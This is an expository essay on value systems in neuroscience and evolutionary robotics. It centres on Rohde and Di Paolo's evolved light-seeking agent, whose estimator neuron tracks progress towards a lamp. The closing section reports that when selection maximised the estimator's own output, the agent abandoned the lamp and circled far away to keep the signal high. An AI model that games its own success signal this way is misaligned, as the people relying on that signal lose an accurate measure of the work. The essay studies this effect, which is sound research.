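# When an evolved agent's internal progress signal counts as a representation of value

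## Value systems, minimal agents and the question about them

In neuroscience and robotics, a value system is a part of a brain or controller that supposedly judges what is good or bad for the agent and directs its learning accordingly. The idea grew out of a theory of how brains organise themselves. Robot builders adopted it in the 1990s because a robot that learns without a teacher needs an internal way to tell useful movements from useless ones. Researchers have since evolved simulated creatures with an internal signal that looks much like the output of a value system. Some are minimal agents, with so few sensors, motors and neurons that a person can work out completely how they operate, which makes them useful for studying whether such a signal represents value.

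In one simple case, a small two-wheeled agent with two light sensors moves around a simulated plane with a single lamp. It performs phototaxis, meaning it moves towards light. One of its neurons has no connection to the motors. That neuron's activity is low while the agent is far from the lamp, rises as the agent approaches and stays high after it arrives. The question is whether this activity is a judgement that things are going well, a representation of nearness to the lamp, or merely a correlate of nearness.

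An internal state can correlate with something without representing it. A car's engine gets hotter as the car climbs towards a mountain pass, but nobody thinks the engine represents the pass or judges it to be good. The correlation also depends on how the car gets there, since a towed car arrives with a cold engine. Calling the neuron's activity a representation adds the claim that it stands for something, and so could misrepresent it. Calling it a judgement adds the claim that the agent treats the outcome as good or bad, in some way that affects what it does or learns. The neutral term is "progress signal", meaning an internal activity that tracks how well the agent is doing at a task, whatever else that activity may be.

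### Four things called value

Part of the difficulty is the word "value", which researchers use for at least four different things. In the case of the lamp they come apart like this:

- *Reward* is a number that the agent receives at a particular moment, such as 1 on reaching the lamp and 0 at all other times.
- *Expected future reward* is a forecast of how much reward is still to come from where the agent is now.
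- *Progress towards a goal* is how far the agent has got with a task, by a yardstick such as its distance from the lamp. An observer can measure it without looking inside the agent at all.
- *What is good for the agent itself* concerns the agent's own continued existence, at least on the view of Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, who tie value to whatever helps or harms a process that sustains itself.

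A moth can make progress toward a candle and still be burned by it. The simulated agent is different because the lamp neither feeds nor hurts it, and it isn't obvious that anything could benefit the agent.

Reward and expected future reward have exact definitions in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from a state $s$ if it follows that policy from then on:

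$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what may happen under the policy, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent usually has to learn $V$ from experience, and it can do so by means of the temporal-difference error, the gap between its forecast at one step and a better-informed forecast one step later:

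$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If $\delta_t$ is positive, things have gone better than the agent's estimate implied, and the agent raises its estimate for the state it just left. If $\delta_t$ is negative, it lowers the estimate.

A corridor example shows how these quantities differ. The agent starts three steps from the lamp, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent receives a single reward of 1 on the step that reaches the lamp, which ends the trial. Under the policy "always step forward", the value is 0.81 at three steps from the lamp, 0.9 at two and 1 at one. Plotting a neuron's activity against distance could not show whether it carried this value function or a progress signal. If the policy changes to "always step back", the value drops to 0 at all three places, although their distances from the lamp are unchanged.

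Once the agent's estimates are right, steady progress produces no temporal-difference error, because the agent already expected it. The error on the first step forward, for example, is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$. So a neuron whose activity rises on the way to a lamp might encode expected reward, distance, or something correlated with both, but it can't encode temporal-difference error if the agent has finished learning about the lamp.

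### Neuronal group selection

Roboticists took the term "value system" from the neurobiologist Gerald Edelman, who first proposed his theory of neuronal group selection in 1978. Edelman thought two facts about animals counted against the view that the brain is a computer following instructions. First, brains within a species differ in their fine wiring far more than any engineered machine could tolerate, yet the animals still behave in ways typical of their kind. Second, the world does not reach a newborn animal already sorted into objects and events. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) proposed that brains work by selection, which makes the variation raw material rather than a defect. His models were natural selection and the immune system, which multiplies whichever of its many cells happen to fit an invader.

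The process starts in the embryo. Cells divide, migrate, stick to one another and die in ways that genes don't fix exactly, producing a large stock of neuronal groups, each made up of hundreds to thousands of tightly interconnected neurons. Edelman calls this stock the primary repertoire. As the animal moves about, at first clumsily and in varied ways, its experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others without much change to the anatomy. The strengthened circuits form a secondary repertoire, which is more likely to respond when something similar happens again. Meanwhile, the brain's separate maps (of the visual field or of touch, for example) exchange signals in both directions over many parallel connections. Edelman calls this exchange "reentry" and holds that it keeps the maps coordinated.

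Selection needs a criterion. In evolution, reproduction supplies one, but synapses have no offspring. Edelman fills the gap with values, by which he means biases that evolution has built into the body and brain. His example of a simple one is "seeing is better than not seeing". In a simulated brain this becomes a rule: when the centre of the retina receives strong stimulation, strengthen the synapses that were active shortly before, since they may have produced the movement that brought the object into view. A stripped-down version of such a rule is

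$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, v(t) \, e_{ij}(t)$$

where $\Delta w_{ij}$ is the change in the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, $v(t)$ is the value signal and $e_{ij}(t)$ is a fading trace of how active that connection has recently been. In reinforcement-learning terms $v$ plays the part of reward, except that the agent generates it internally. Nothing in the rule describes how to move an eye.

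Sporns and Edelman (1993) applied the scheme to reaching. An arm with several joints can bring the hand to the same spot in many ways, so the target's position alone doesn't settle what each joint should do, a difficulty physiologists call Bernstein's problem. The arm belonged to Darwin III, a stationary simulated organism with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm that has a sense of touch in its last segment. At first the arm flails. Occasionally a flail brings the hand close to an object, which activates the value system and strengthens the connections that were just in use. The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska notes in *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development* (1996) that flails that miss don't change the connections. With practice the hand goes to the target. Different copies of Darwin III come to behave similarly, though never identically.

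When the modellers removed the value networks, the behaviour did not converge. This doesn't prove that the networks had been doing the judging, because any learner that changes only when a reinforcement signal arrives will stop learning without that signal, whatever produces it. Better evidence for Edelman's view is that Darwin III learned distinctions its values didn't specify. After eight trials with each of 55 objects, it treated striped, bumpy objects differently from smooth or unstriped ones, although stripes were not part of any value scheme. Edelman concludes that categories depend on value without being spelled out in it, though he concedes that the designers' choices of networks and stimuli could have unintentionally biased the outcome.

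### Value systems in robots

That worry was one reason for moving to a real robot. Darwin IV was a nervous system simulated on a supercomputer, which controlled by radio a wheeled robot with a camera and a magnetic snout. The robot collected coloured blocks and, after a series of contacts in which its snout picked up value signals, learned to sort them by how much light they reflected. When the experimenters cut or disturbed the value circuits, the robot did not sort the blocks. *Multilevel analysis of classical conditioning in a behaving real world artifact* (Verschure, Wray and colleagues, 1995) extended this work to conditioning, in which an animal or robot comes to respond to one stimulus because it has regularly occurred together with another.

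Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier then recommended value systems for robot design in general. In their textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), they argued that an autonomous agent must have some way to judge what is good for it, and that a value system provides one. Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, call the resulting designs "value system architectures" and describe their common structure. One part of the controller generates behaviour through sensorimotor coupling, a closed loop in which the agent's movements change what it senses and what it senses changes how it moves. The value system is outside this loop. It receives information about how well the agent is doing and outputs a signal for good or bad, which adjusts the connections in the part that generates behaviour. This process is called value-guided learning, and it strengthens whatever makes the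 value system's output high.

The plan assumes that the behaving part follows the signal and does not affect what counts as good. It also assumes that the value system does not change in response to its own evaluations. Sporns and Edelman held that evolution has already specified the value system in the embryo, though they allowed that several value systems might interact.

Later roboticists kept the term and loosened its meaning. In *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, Merrick (2010) treats a value system as whatever makes some stimuli matter more than others to a robot. Merrick fitted a Lego robot with several value systems and used their output as the reward for Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the expected future reward of each action in each state. One of these systems rewarded unfamiliar stimuli. A stimulus lost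 its novelty while it was present and regained it while it was absent. This system does not refer to a task or to anything that is good for the robot, so its output is value only in the sense of reward. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) instead describes a utility function that assigns a number to every state, so that the robot can reach a goal by moving to states with higher numbers. That comes close to a progress signal, or to a value function.

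Pfeifer later became more cautious. In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) still list value among their design principles, but they call the principle "extremely vague" and admit that they have no satisfactory account of it. They count even a household robot's cameras, legs and hands as part of its value system, because the designer chose them with the robot's tasks in mind, and they locate the value in the designer's head. If they are right about where the value lies, a robot's value system contains someone else's decision about what is good, and its output is not really the robot's own judgement.

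The connection with reinforcement learning was easy to see but took a while to surface. The neuroscientist Karl Friston worked at Edelman's institute in the early 1990s. In his memoir *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain* (2012), Friston recalls pointing out at a group meeting that learning by value has formal links with dynamic programming, the mathematics of finding the best long-run course of action. Edelman, who distrusted mathematical formulations, sent him to the library for six months to read the great biologists. The two later wrote about value learning together, with the mathematics in an appendix.

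### A ghost in the machine?

Rutkowska was among the first to ask whether value systems explain as much as they seem to. In her 1996 talk, and again in a 1997 paper, she wondered whether they were a "vestigial" ghost in the machine, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's mocking name for a mind that sits inside the body and steers it. Edelman's group had set out to do without such a mind, but Rutkowska suspected that a small one remained in the value systems.

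Her complaint begins with the arm, whose designers take an observer's description of the task, getting the hand to the object, and build it into the agent as a working part. Unlike a goal in a traditional artificial-intelligence program, the value scheme doesn't plan movements, but it does specify in advance what counts as having finished, and in that respect it is a goal. Saying that evolution put it there only postpones the problem, since someone still has to explain how a value scheme evolves. This seems fair, but it is a demand for more explanation and no reason to doubt that evolution gave animals value schemes such as hunger.

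Rutkowska also doubted that Darwin III acquires reaching in any strong sense. Newly hatched chicks peck widely around a grain and after a couple of weeks hit it reliably. Chicks wearing prisms that shift the image sideways also learn to group their pecks more tightly, but the pecks still land to one side of the grain. Practice has made a coordination the chick already had more precise. Darwin III's training records look rather similar, and she asks how different its learning is from that kind of tuning.

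Her best argument, and I think the one that later work bears out, rests on a concrete case, though it would be easy to put in the first person.

In 1995 Scheier and Pfeifer built a robot that learned which objects it could grasp, which it could push and which it should ignore. It could learn this because they had given it one explicit value for grasping and another for pushing. Human infants also slap and shake things. The robot was physically capable of both and might have done either by chance, but neither could have become a habit, because no value scheme would have reinforced it. Infants surely can't have a separate built-in value for everything they come to do. In the 1997 paper Rutkowska concluded that real flexibility needs "some more general purpose style of value".

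Pfeifer and Scheier acknowledge a trade-off in their textbook. A very specific value system leaves the agent little freedom in what it learns, while a very general one hardly constrains its behaviour. A value for having the hand near an object, for example, leads the agent to learn reaching and not much else. Robots that seek out whatever they predict badly are at the general extreme. Merrick reports the standard criticism of these robots, which is that random events, such as sensor noise, are always hard to predict but give the robot nothing to learn. The value for Darwin III's eye, "seeing is better than not seeing", falls somewhere between these extremes, so Rutkowska's objection is weaker against the eye than against the arm.

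The objection and the trade-off both concern how useful a value system can be. Neither addresses the more basic assumption that the system's signal keeps tracking success while learning changes the behaviour around it. Darwin III's designers ensured this when they wired the detector. Whether it holds when nobody has wired the detector by hand is an open question, which researchers can study using artificial evolution.

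### How evolution designs a controller

In evolutionary robotics, the experimenter decides what an agent should achieve, and a search procedure looks for a controller that achieves it. The search starts with a population of random controllers, each encoded as a list of numbers, its genes. Each controller drives a simulated agent for a while, and a fitness function scores the result, for instance by rewarding closeness to a lamp. The computer then copies the best controllers with small random changes and repeats the cycle. Rohde and Di Paolo used a population of 30 and bred from the best third. The controllers' genes ranged from 0 to 1. Some set the strengths of connections, and others determined whether a connection existed, with a value above 0.6 meaning that it did.

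Fitness is also measured from outside the agent, and Rutkowska points out how much it resembles a built-in value scheme. But a value signal acts inside the agent during its lifetime, whereas the fitness score is calculated after the trial and never reaches the agent. If an evolved agent has a signal of its own progress, it must therefore produce that signal from its sensors and internal state.

The controller is often a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, a small network whose neurons change smoothly over time. Each neuron $i$ in a network of $N$ neurons obeys

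$$\tau_i \frac{da_i(t)}{dt} = -a_i(t) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_{ij} w_{ij}\, \sigma\big(a_j(t) + b_j\big) + I_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its time constant, which sets how slowly it responds. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if that connection exists and 0 if it doesn't. The bias $b_j$ shifts the point at which neuron $j$ responds, $I_i$ is outside input, such as a light sensor's reading, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each neuron's activation drifts towards the sum of what it currently receives, and decays if it receives nothing.

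The time constants matter because they let slow neurons act as a kind of memory. In Rohde and Di Paolo's simulations they could range from 16 to 516 time steps. After 16 steps without input, a neuron at the fast end keeps about 36 per cent of its activation, while one at the slow end keeps about 97 per cent. Yamauchi and Beer (1994) and Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2002) evolved networks that used their internal dynamics to learn during a lifetime, with fixed connection strengths and no separate learning module. Rohde and Di Paolo take such cases as a warning against assuming that behaviour and learning must have different machinery, though they grant that in some brains they may.

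Researchers keep these agents tiny so that they can find out what evolution has built, which is often not what an engineer would have designed. Rutkowska describes a robot, evolved by Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1995), that found its way to the centre of a circular arena and stayed there. When its makers analysed the network, they found no sensory or motor subsystem and no component that detected the centre. In a network of a few neurons, a researcher can list every input to a progress signal, work out what the signal does in each situation, and then change the agent's behaviour to see whether the signal still tracks anything. Nobody can yet do that for a brain. Rohde and Di Paolo evolved their 2006 light-seeking agent for this kind of analysis, and they say that it models no actual brain structure. They use it to test the general claim that activity which goes along with success must come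 from something that judges success, a claim that a single well-understood counterexample can refute.

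## How a light-seeking agent evolved a signal of its own progress

Rohde and Di Paolo evolved agents to find a lamp and to have one neuron that became more active the better the agent was doing. This neuron, the estimator, has an output $E$ between 0 and 1. It sends no connections to other neurons, so it lasted through the generations only because the experimenters gave higher scores to agents whose estimator was accurate. This selection explains why $E$ goes along with success, but not how it can, since the agent has no sensor that measures its distance from the lamp.

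### The agent and its task

The agent is a disc 4 units across with a wheel on either side. Two neurons control each wheel, one driving it forwards and the other backwards. The wheel's speed is the difference between their outputs, multiplied by an evolved gain, plus a little noise. One light sensor faces 60° to the left of straight ahead and the other 60° to the right. Each covers half a circle, so the two fields overlap in front. A sensor reads 1 if the lamp is anywhere in its field and 0 if it isn't, so a lamp 10 units away produces the same reading as one 100 units away.

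A trial lasts 3,000 to 4,000 time steps. Four to six lamps appear one after another, each at a random angle and 40 to 120 units from the agent's current position, and each stays for 500 to 1,300 steps. Researchers still use tasks like this. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), for example, an agent meets five lights in turn, each at a random bearing and 15 to 25 units away, and earns reward according to how brightly the light falls on its centre.

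Before the first lamp appears, the agent spends 20 to 120 unscored steps in the dark. Rohde and Di Paolo added these steps because an estimator could otherwise have matched a typical approach without responding to the lamp. Neurons in a CTRNN can build up activity slowly, and successful approaches look much alike, so if every trial had begun in the same way, an output that rose at the right speed could have been enough.

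The genes also determined the size of the network, which could have up to five hidden neurons between the sensors and the outputs. These neurons could connect to one another in loops and respond quickly or slowly, so an agent could have evolved some memory of where it had been and used that memory to work out its distance from the lamp.

### Scoring the approach and the estimate

The fitness of an agent on one trial is

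$$F = F_D F_E + 0.001\,F_D$$

where $F_D$ measures how well the agent approaches the lamps and $F_E$ measures how accurately $E$ follows its progress. Because the formula multiplies the two, neither ability earns much without the other. An agent with $F_D = 0.6$ and a useless estimator scores 0.0006, while a clumsier agent with $F_D = 0.3$ and a barely working estimator, $F_E = 0.1$, scores about 0.03, or fifty times as much. The small second term matters at the start of evolution, when hardly any agent has a working estimator and the product is near zero for all of them. It puts agents that approach the lamp slightly ahead of those that don't. A slight lead is enough, because the agents that breed are the top third, however narrow the margin.

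The approach score is

$$F_D = \frac{1 - M^2}{T} \int_0^T \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d(t)}{d(t_0)}\right) dt$$

where $T$ is the length of the trial, $d(t)$ is the distance from the agent to the lamp and $t_0$ is the moment when the current lamp appeared. The expression inside the integral is the share of the original distance that the agent has covered. If a lamp appeared 80 units away and is now 20 units away, the share is 0.75. If the agent has wandered further off than it started, the share is 0. The score averages this share over the trial, so it favours agents that arrive early and stay.

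The factor $1 - M^2$ lowers the score of an agent that always turns the same way. $M$ is an eighth of the average difference between the two wheel speeds, after each is divided by the gain. Ignoring noise, the divided speeds lie between −1 and 1, so $M$ cannot exceed 0.25 and the penalty cannot exceed about 6 per cent. An agent that ends up circling the lamp can therefore still score well.

The estimation score needs a quantity for $E$ to match. Writing $c(t)$ for closeness, the score is

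$$F_E = \sqrt{\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{e(E, c)}{e(\bar{c}, c)}\right) \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{e(\dot{E}, \dot{c})}{e(0, \dot{c})}\right)}$$

where $e(x, y)$ is the squared difference between $x$ and $y$, added up over the trial. The first factor concerns the level of $E$. It compares the errors that $E$ makes with those of a constant guess, fixed at the average closeness $\bar{c}$ for the trial. The second factor does the same for rates of change, $\dot{E}$ and $\dot{c}$, and compares $\dot{E}$ with the guess that nothing ever changes. Each rate is an average over a sliding window of 250 steps, which is the same as the net change across the window divided by 250. The second factor therefore concerns changes over a few hundred steps and not from one step to the next.

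To illustrate the first factor, suppose a trial has three equally long phases in which closeness is 0, 0.5 and 1. A constant guess of 0.5 has a total squared error of 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5. An estimator that outputs 0, 0.5 and 0.8 has an error of 0.04, so the first factor is 1 − 0.04/0.5 = 0.92. Three crude levels can therefore give a high score if they come in the right order. In reverse order (0.8, 0.5, 0), the error is 1.64, which is worse than the constant guess, so the factor is 0.

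The published formula for $F_E$ needs a correction. It uses $d$, which Rohde and Di Paolo define as distance, but an estimator that matched distance would have to fall as the agent approached the lamp. Their plots show $d$ between 0 and 1, and they describe it as dropping to 0 when a lamp jumps away from the agent. That fits closeness, most likely the share of the trip completed, which $F_D$ averages and which is 0 when a new lamp appears. If so, the experimenters selected $E$ for matching progress, meaning that share. A value of 0.5 would then mean 20 units to go if the lamp appeared 40 units away, and 60 units to go if it appeared 120 units away.

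Each agent went through six trials. Its worst trial counted twice as much toward its final score as its second worst, which counted twice as much as its third worst, and so on. The worst trial thus had about 51 per cent of the total weight and the best less than 2 per cent, so an agent gained almost nothing from a single lucky run.

### The network that evolved

The agent that Rohde and Di Paolo chose to describe uses almost none of the available network features. It has no hidden neurons, no loops and no slow neurons. Three connections link the sensors to the motor neurons. The estimator receives input only from the two sensors, with the left one exciting it and the right one inhibiting it.

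The sensors can give only four combinations of readings, and each corresponds to one kind of movement and one value of $E$. The lamp positions in the table follow from the directions the sensors face.

| Position of the lamp | Left sensor | Right sensor | Movement | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30° of straight behind | off | off | slowly forwards, curving slightly right | about 0 |
| 30° to 150° to the right | off | on | sharper turn to the right | about 0 |
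| Within 30° of straight ahead | on | on | fast and almost straight, drifting right | about 0.5 |
| 30° to 150° to the left | on | off | turn to the left | about 0.8 |

Each wheel behaves as if it had a brake that is released by light on the opposite sensor. Light on the right sensor, for example, releases the left wheel, which turns the agent to the right. The function $\sigma$ gives $E$ a value of 0.8 when the estimator's net input is about 1.4, and 0.5 when it is 0, so when the left sensor is already on, light on the right sensor lowers that input by about 1.4.

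This makes little sense as a standard of judgement. Rohde and Di Paolo put it as "seeing on the left eye is good", while seeing on the right eye, or not at all, is bad. Neither the agent's body nor the lamps favour one side. Yet when they plotted $E$ and closeness over a whole trial, the two curves followed each other with what they call amazing accuracy, given how little the agent can sense.

### From search to orbit

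The agent's path explains this. When a lamp appears behind the agent or to its right, the agent turns right until its left sensor comes on. The lamp is then just inside the overlap of the two sensors' fields, and the agent sets off quickly.

The agent drifts slightly to the right as it drives, so the lamp moves towards the left of its field of view. Once the lamp is more than 30° to the left, the right sensor switches off and the agent turns left. This brings the lamp back into the right sensor's field, the agent drives almost straight again, and the cycle repeats. The left sensor stays on throughout the approach while the right one switches on and off, and the path consists of nearly straight pieces joined by short left turns.

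Nothing in the network switches the agent from approaching to circling. The change comes from geometry. If the agent moves at speed $v$ in a straight line, and the lamp is at distance $r$ and at an angle $\beta$ to the left of its heading, the angle grows at the rate

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{v \sin\beta}{r}$$

At the edge of the right sensor's field, $\beta$ is 30°, so the rate is $v/(2r)$, which is ten times higher at 10 units from the lamp than at 100. When the agent is far away, the lamp takes a long time to leave the right sensor's field, and a short left turn brings it back. As the agent gets nearer, the lamp leaves sooner and the left turn takes longer to bring it back. Eventually the lamp moves leftwards as fast as the agent can turn, so the right sensor stays off and the agent circles the lamp anticlockwise.

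Approaching a light and then orbiting it seems to be a natural solution for such agents. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes another evolved light-seeking robot that does this, also without switching between two sets of internal rules. The time it spends on each step of its cycle varies more during the approach than in orbit. Each trial during evolution lasted only 10 time units, but the evolved robot stayed near the light for periods orders of magnitude longer.

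### Why the left sensor indicates nearness

On this path, each sensor reading corresponds to a particular stage of the trip. The left sensor is off only before the agent has located the lamp, while the lamp is far away, and $E$ is then about 0. Both sensors are on during the straight parts of the approach, when $E$ is about 0.5. Only the left sensor stays on while the agent is circling, and $E$ settles at about 0.8. Once the agent has found the lamp, it keeps the lamp where the left sensor can detect it. Its neurons hold no memory of having found the lamp, and they don't need to, because its position and heading carry that information.

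Three levels would give only a coarse signal, but the flicker of the right sensor makes it finer. Suppose that over some stretch of the approach both sensors are on for a fraction $p$ of the time, and only the left one for the rest. The average of $E$ over that stretch is

$$\bar{E} = 0.5\,p + 0.8\,(1 - p)$$

The straight pieces are long early in the approach and shorter later. For illustration, suppose $p$ is 0.9 early on, meaning that both sensors are on for 225 steps in a window of 250. The average of $E$ is then 0.53. It rises to 0.65 if $p$ later drops to 0.5, and reaches 0.8 in orbit, where $p$ is 0. So the average rises smoothly as the agent nears the light, although $E$ itself keeps jumping between two values. Nothing in the agent computes this average, since no other part of the agent uses the estimator's output, so an observer has to record $E$ and average it to get the smooth signal.

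Even on this path, $E$ cannot match closeness perfectly. At the start of an approach, closeness is near 0 but $E$ is already about 0.5. The flicker also depends on the agent's current distance from the lamp, while closeness, if it means the share of the trip completed, depends on where the lamp first appeared. An agent 40 units from a lamp produces the same flicker whether it is just setting out or has already travelled 40 units. $E$ is therefore better described as a rough guide to distance, which usually tracks progress in these trials.

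On a different path, $E$ would not be a guide to either. An agent that drove straight at the lamp would have both sensors on, and $E$ would stay at 0.5 from 120 units out until it arrived. An agent that drove anticlockwise around the lamp in a huge circle would have only its left sensor on, and $E$ would stay at 0.8 although the agent never got nearer.

Suppose someone mirrored the agent's behaviour by swapping left and right in the wiring of the wheels, but left the estimator and its inputs unchanged. The agent would find lamps exactly as well as before, since the task is the same on both sides. But it would now search by turning left, approach with its right sensor on, and circle the lamp clockwise. $E$ would be highest while the agent was still turning towards a lamp on its left, about 0.5 on the straight parts of the approach, and about 0 once it had arrived. The progress signal would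 therefore be backwards, in the same reversed order that scored 0 in the earlier example.

People can also judge distance with an on-off sensor by moving. Di Paolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Lenay in which blindfolded people wore a light sensor on one forefinger and felt a touch on the skin whenever it picked up the light. They could find only the general direction of the light with the wrist held still, but could learn to perceive its distance as well when the wrist was free to move. But a person can feel how the wrist and elbow are bent, and the angles at which the two joints point the sensor at the light give some information about its distance. The estimator gets no information about the wheels, and can do without it only because the wheels always respond to the sensors in the same way.

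The steering would work without the estimator, but the estimator's accuracy depends on the steering. This is unexpected if one thinks of a value system as a separate part that observes behaviour and judges it. The estimator looks like such a part on a wiring diagram, since it plays no role in steering and its activity rises with success. Di Paolo and colleagues point out that the arrangement is circular if the estimator is supposed to tell the agent whether its behaviour is successful, because it can do so only while the behaviour keeps its usual form.

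### The last lamp

$E$ and closeness diverge at one point in the trial that Rohde and Di Paolo plot. At about step 2,800, the lamp disappears and a new one appears some way off, so closeness drops to 0. But the new lamp happens to be in the left sensor's field, so the agent doesn't have to search. It immediately starts its flickering approach, and $E$ stays fairly high although the lamp is far away.

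The geometry of the sensors suggests that such episodes are common. The left sensor covers half of the agent's surroundings, so if new lamps are equally likely to appear in any direction, about half of them will be in its field, and a third will be in its field alone. An agent that was circling the previous lamp also had only its left sensor on, so in those cases its readings are the same just before and just after the jump. An estimator that used only the current readings could not detect the jump.

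Rohde and Di Paolo prefer to see the episode as a case in which $E$ measures performance better than closeness does, because $E$ expresses the agent's "justified optimism" that it will soon be at the lamp. They acknowledge that one could also see it as an unavoidable error by an agent with very limited means. Their preferred interpretation has some merit, because an agent that has already located the lamp is better placed than one at the same distance that still has to search, and closeness doesn't measure that difference.

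But "soon" is too strong. Two lamps in the same direction, one 40 units away and the other 120, produce the same reading at first, although the second trip is three times as long. At that moment, $E$ only distinguishes a lamp the agent has located from one it hasn't. Besides, $E$ comes out ahead by the experimenters' own standard, since their formula counts the episode against the agent. Whether the episode was an error depends on what, if anything, $E$ stands for.

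The formula repeatedly conflicted with the experimenters' judgment in this way. Rohde and Di Paolo report that they spent a long time refining $F_E$, and that even the final version sometimes led evolution to replace solutions they thought good with less sophisticated ones. They count this among the main difficulties in designing the experiments. It also shows that they had an idea of good performance that they never fully expressed in a formula.

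### How typical the agent is

These results all come from one agent, which Rohde and Di Paolo selected because it was simple and its way of estimating progress was representative of the strategy that evolved most often. Their 2006 paper doesn't report how many times they ran evolution or how many runs produced this strategy, and the text gives no numerical score for how well $E$ matches closeness. These limits hardly matter if the agent serves as a counterexample, but they matter a good deal for any claim about what evolution tends to produce.

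A later study with much the same method shows how useful such counts are. Rohde (2010), in *Multisensory Perceptual Discrimination in Evolved Networks and Agents*, evolved controllers to judge which of two objects was larger. An output neuron indicated one object with a value above 0.5 and the other with a value below 0.5. When the networks received the sizes directly, 7 of 20 runs produced a network that did well enough. Another 7 produced networks that used the size of only one object and judged whether it was big. When the controller instead had to steer an agent from side to side and sense the objects with four distance-sensing rays, none of the 20 runs produced a controller that judged size reliably.

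Even so, nearly all of these half-successful agents used movement to reach their verdicts. One sometimes steered towards the smaller object, and its verdict then depended on the velocity command it was sending to its motors. Another attended to only one object. It stopped if that object was large and moved back and forth if it was small, which made its output swing back and forth across 0.5. Rohde saw this second pattern very often and reads it as a way of expressing uncertainty, but warns that studying partly working agents closely has limited value.

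The light-seeking agent is therefore not the only one whose estimate depends on how it moves. But a reader who saw only the best of those size-judging agents, without the counts, would not know that the method had failed in all 20 runs. The 2006 paper doesn't give such counts for the light-seeking agent, so its readers can't tell whether that agent was one of many equally good ones or one of very few.

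## What happens when the progress signal steers the agent

A value system is supposed to direct learning, but the estimator in the first experiment directed nothing. In a second experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo used it to direct further artificial evolution of the light seeker. Only three numbers could change, the strengths of the connections from the agent's sensors to its motors. The estimator and its own connections stayed fixed. The original fitness formula had compared $E$ with the agent's closeness to the lamp. The new measure was $E$ itself, so the agents with the highest estimator output reproduced, regardless of their distance from the lamp.

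Rohde and Di Paolo use evolution in place of learning. They treat the search through slightly altered controllers as equivalent to the competition between connections in Edelman's theory. The analogy is loose, since an animal has one brain to adjust, while the search compares many controllers over whole trials. But both processes strengthen whatever makes the value system's output high, which is the feature Rohde and Di Paolo are testing.

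Within 50 generations the agent had stopped seeking light and was driving in a large circle that kept it away from the lamps, although the three connection strengths had changed only a little. The estimator's accuracy score also dropped, even though nobody had altered the estimator.

### Why staying away pays

Some invented numbers show what went wrong. Suppose a lamp stays on for 700 steps, and the original agent spends 100 of them scanning with $E$ at 0, 300 approaching with $E$ at 0.5 and 300 circling with $E$ at 0.8. Its average is

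$$\bar{E} = \frac{100 \times 0 + 300 \times 0.5 + 300 \times 0.8}{700} \approx 0.56$$

An agent that keeps the lamp on its left has an output of 0.8 at any distance, so moving closer to the lamp does not raise its output.

The size of the circle makes no difference to $E$, so a circle 200 units across gives the same value as one 10 units across. Suppose the agent drives anticlockwise around a circle of radius $R$, with the lamp inside it at a distance $a$ from the centre. Seen from the agent, the centre is always 90° to the left, and the lamp is never more than $\arcsin(a/R)$ away from that direction. When the lamp is between 30° and 150° to the left, only the left sensor detects it, so $E$ stays at 0.8 as long as $a/R$ is below $\sin 60°$, or about 0.87.

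A wide circle even has an advantage when the lamp moves, because the new lamp may already be inside it. Each new lamp appears at least 40 units from the agent, so a circle with a radius under 20 units can't contain it, and the agent has to approach again.

Small changes are also enough to turn the old behaviour into the new one. The original agent stops approaching when the lamp drifts out of the right sensor's field as fast as the agent can turn to follow it. For an agent moving at speed $v$ and turning left at a rate $\omega$, this happens at a distance of $v/(2\omega)$ from the lamp, so a slightly weaker left turn lets the agent settle into the 0.8 state further out. Selection on $E$ can favour one such change after another.

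### Semantic drift

Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift. A signal comes to indicate something else because the behaviour that gave it its meaning has changed. Di Paolo and colleagues describe it as a loop in which activity in the value system changes the behaviour, the new behaviour changes what the activity means, and this changes the behaviour again.

What a signal indicates can be written as an average. For an agent with policy $\pi$ and closeness $c$ to the lamp, let

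$$m_\pi(e) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, c \mid E = e \,\right]$$

be its average closeness at the moments when the estimator's output is $e$. For the original agent, $m_\pi(0.8)$ is high, because an output of 0.8 usually means that it is circling the lamp at close range. For the agent in the wide circle, $m_\pi(0.8)$ is low. The rule that turns sensor readings into $E$ is the same in both agents, and only $\pi$ differs.

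Calling this a loop is slightly misleading about the cause. From the first generation to the last, selection favoured agents that kept the lamp on the left and out of the right sensor's field, regardless of what $E$ indicated. The target therefore stayed fixed while the agents' behaviour evolved towards it. One large mutation could have produced the wide circle directly, without a loop. A full loop would need a learning process that also changed the estimator.

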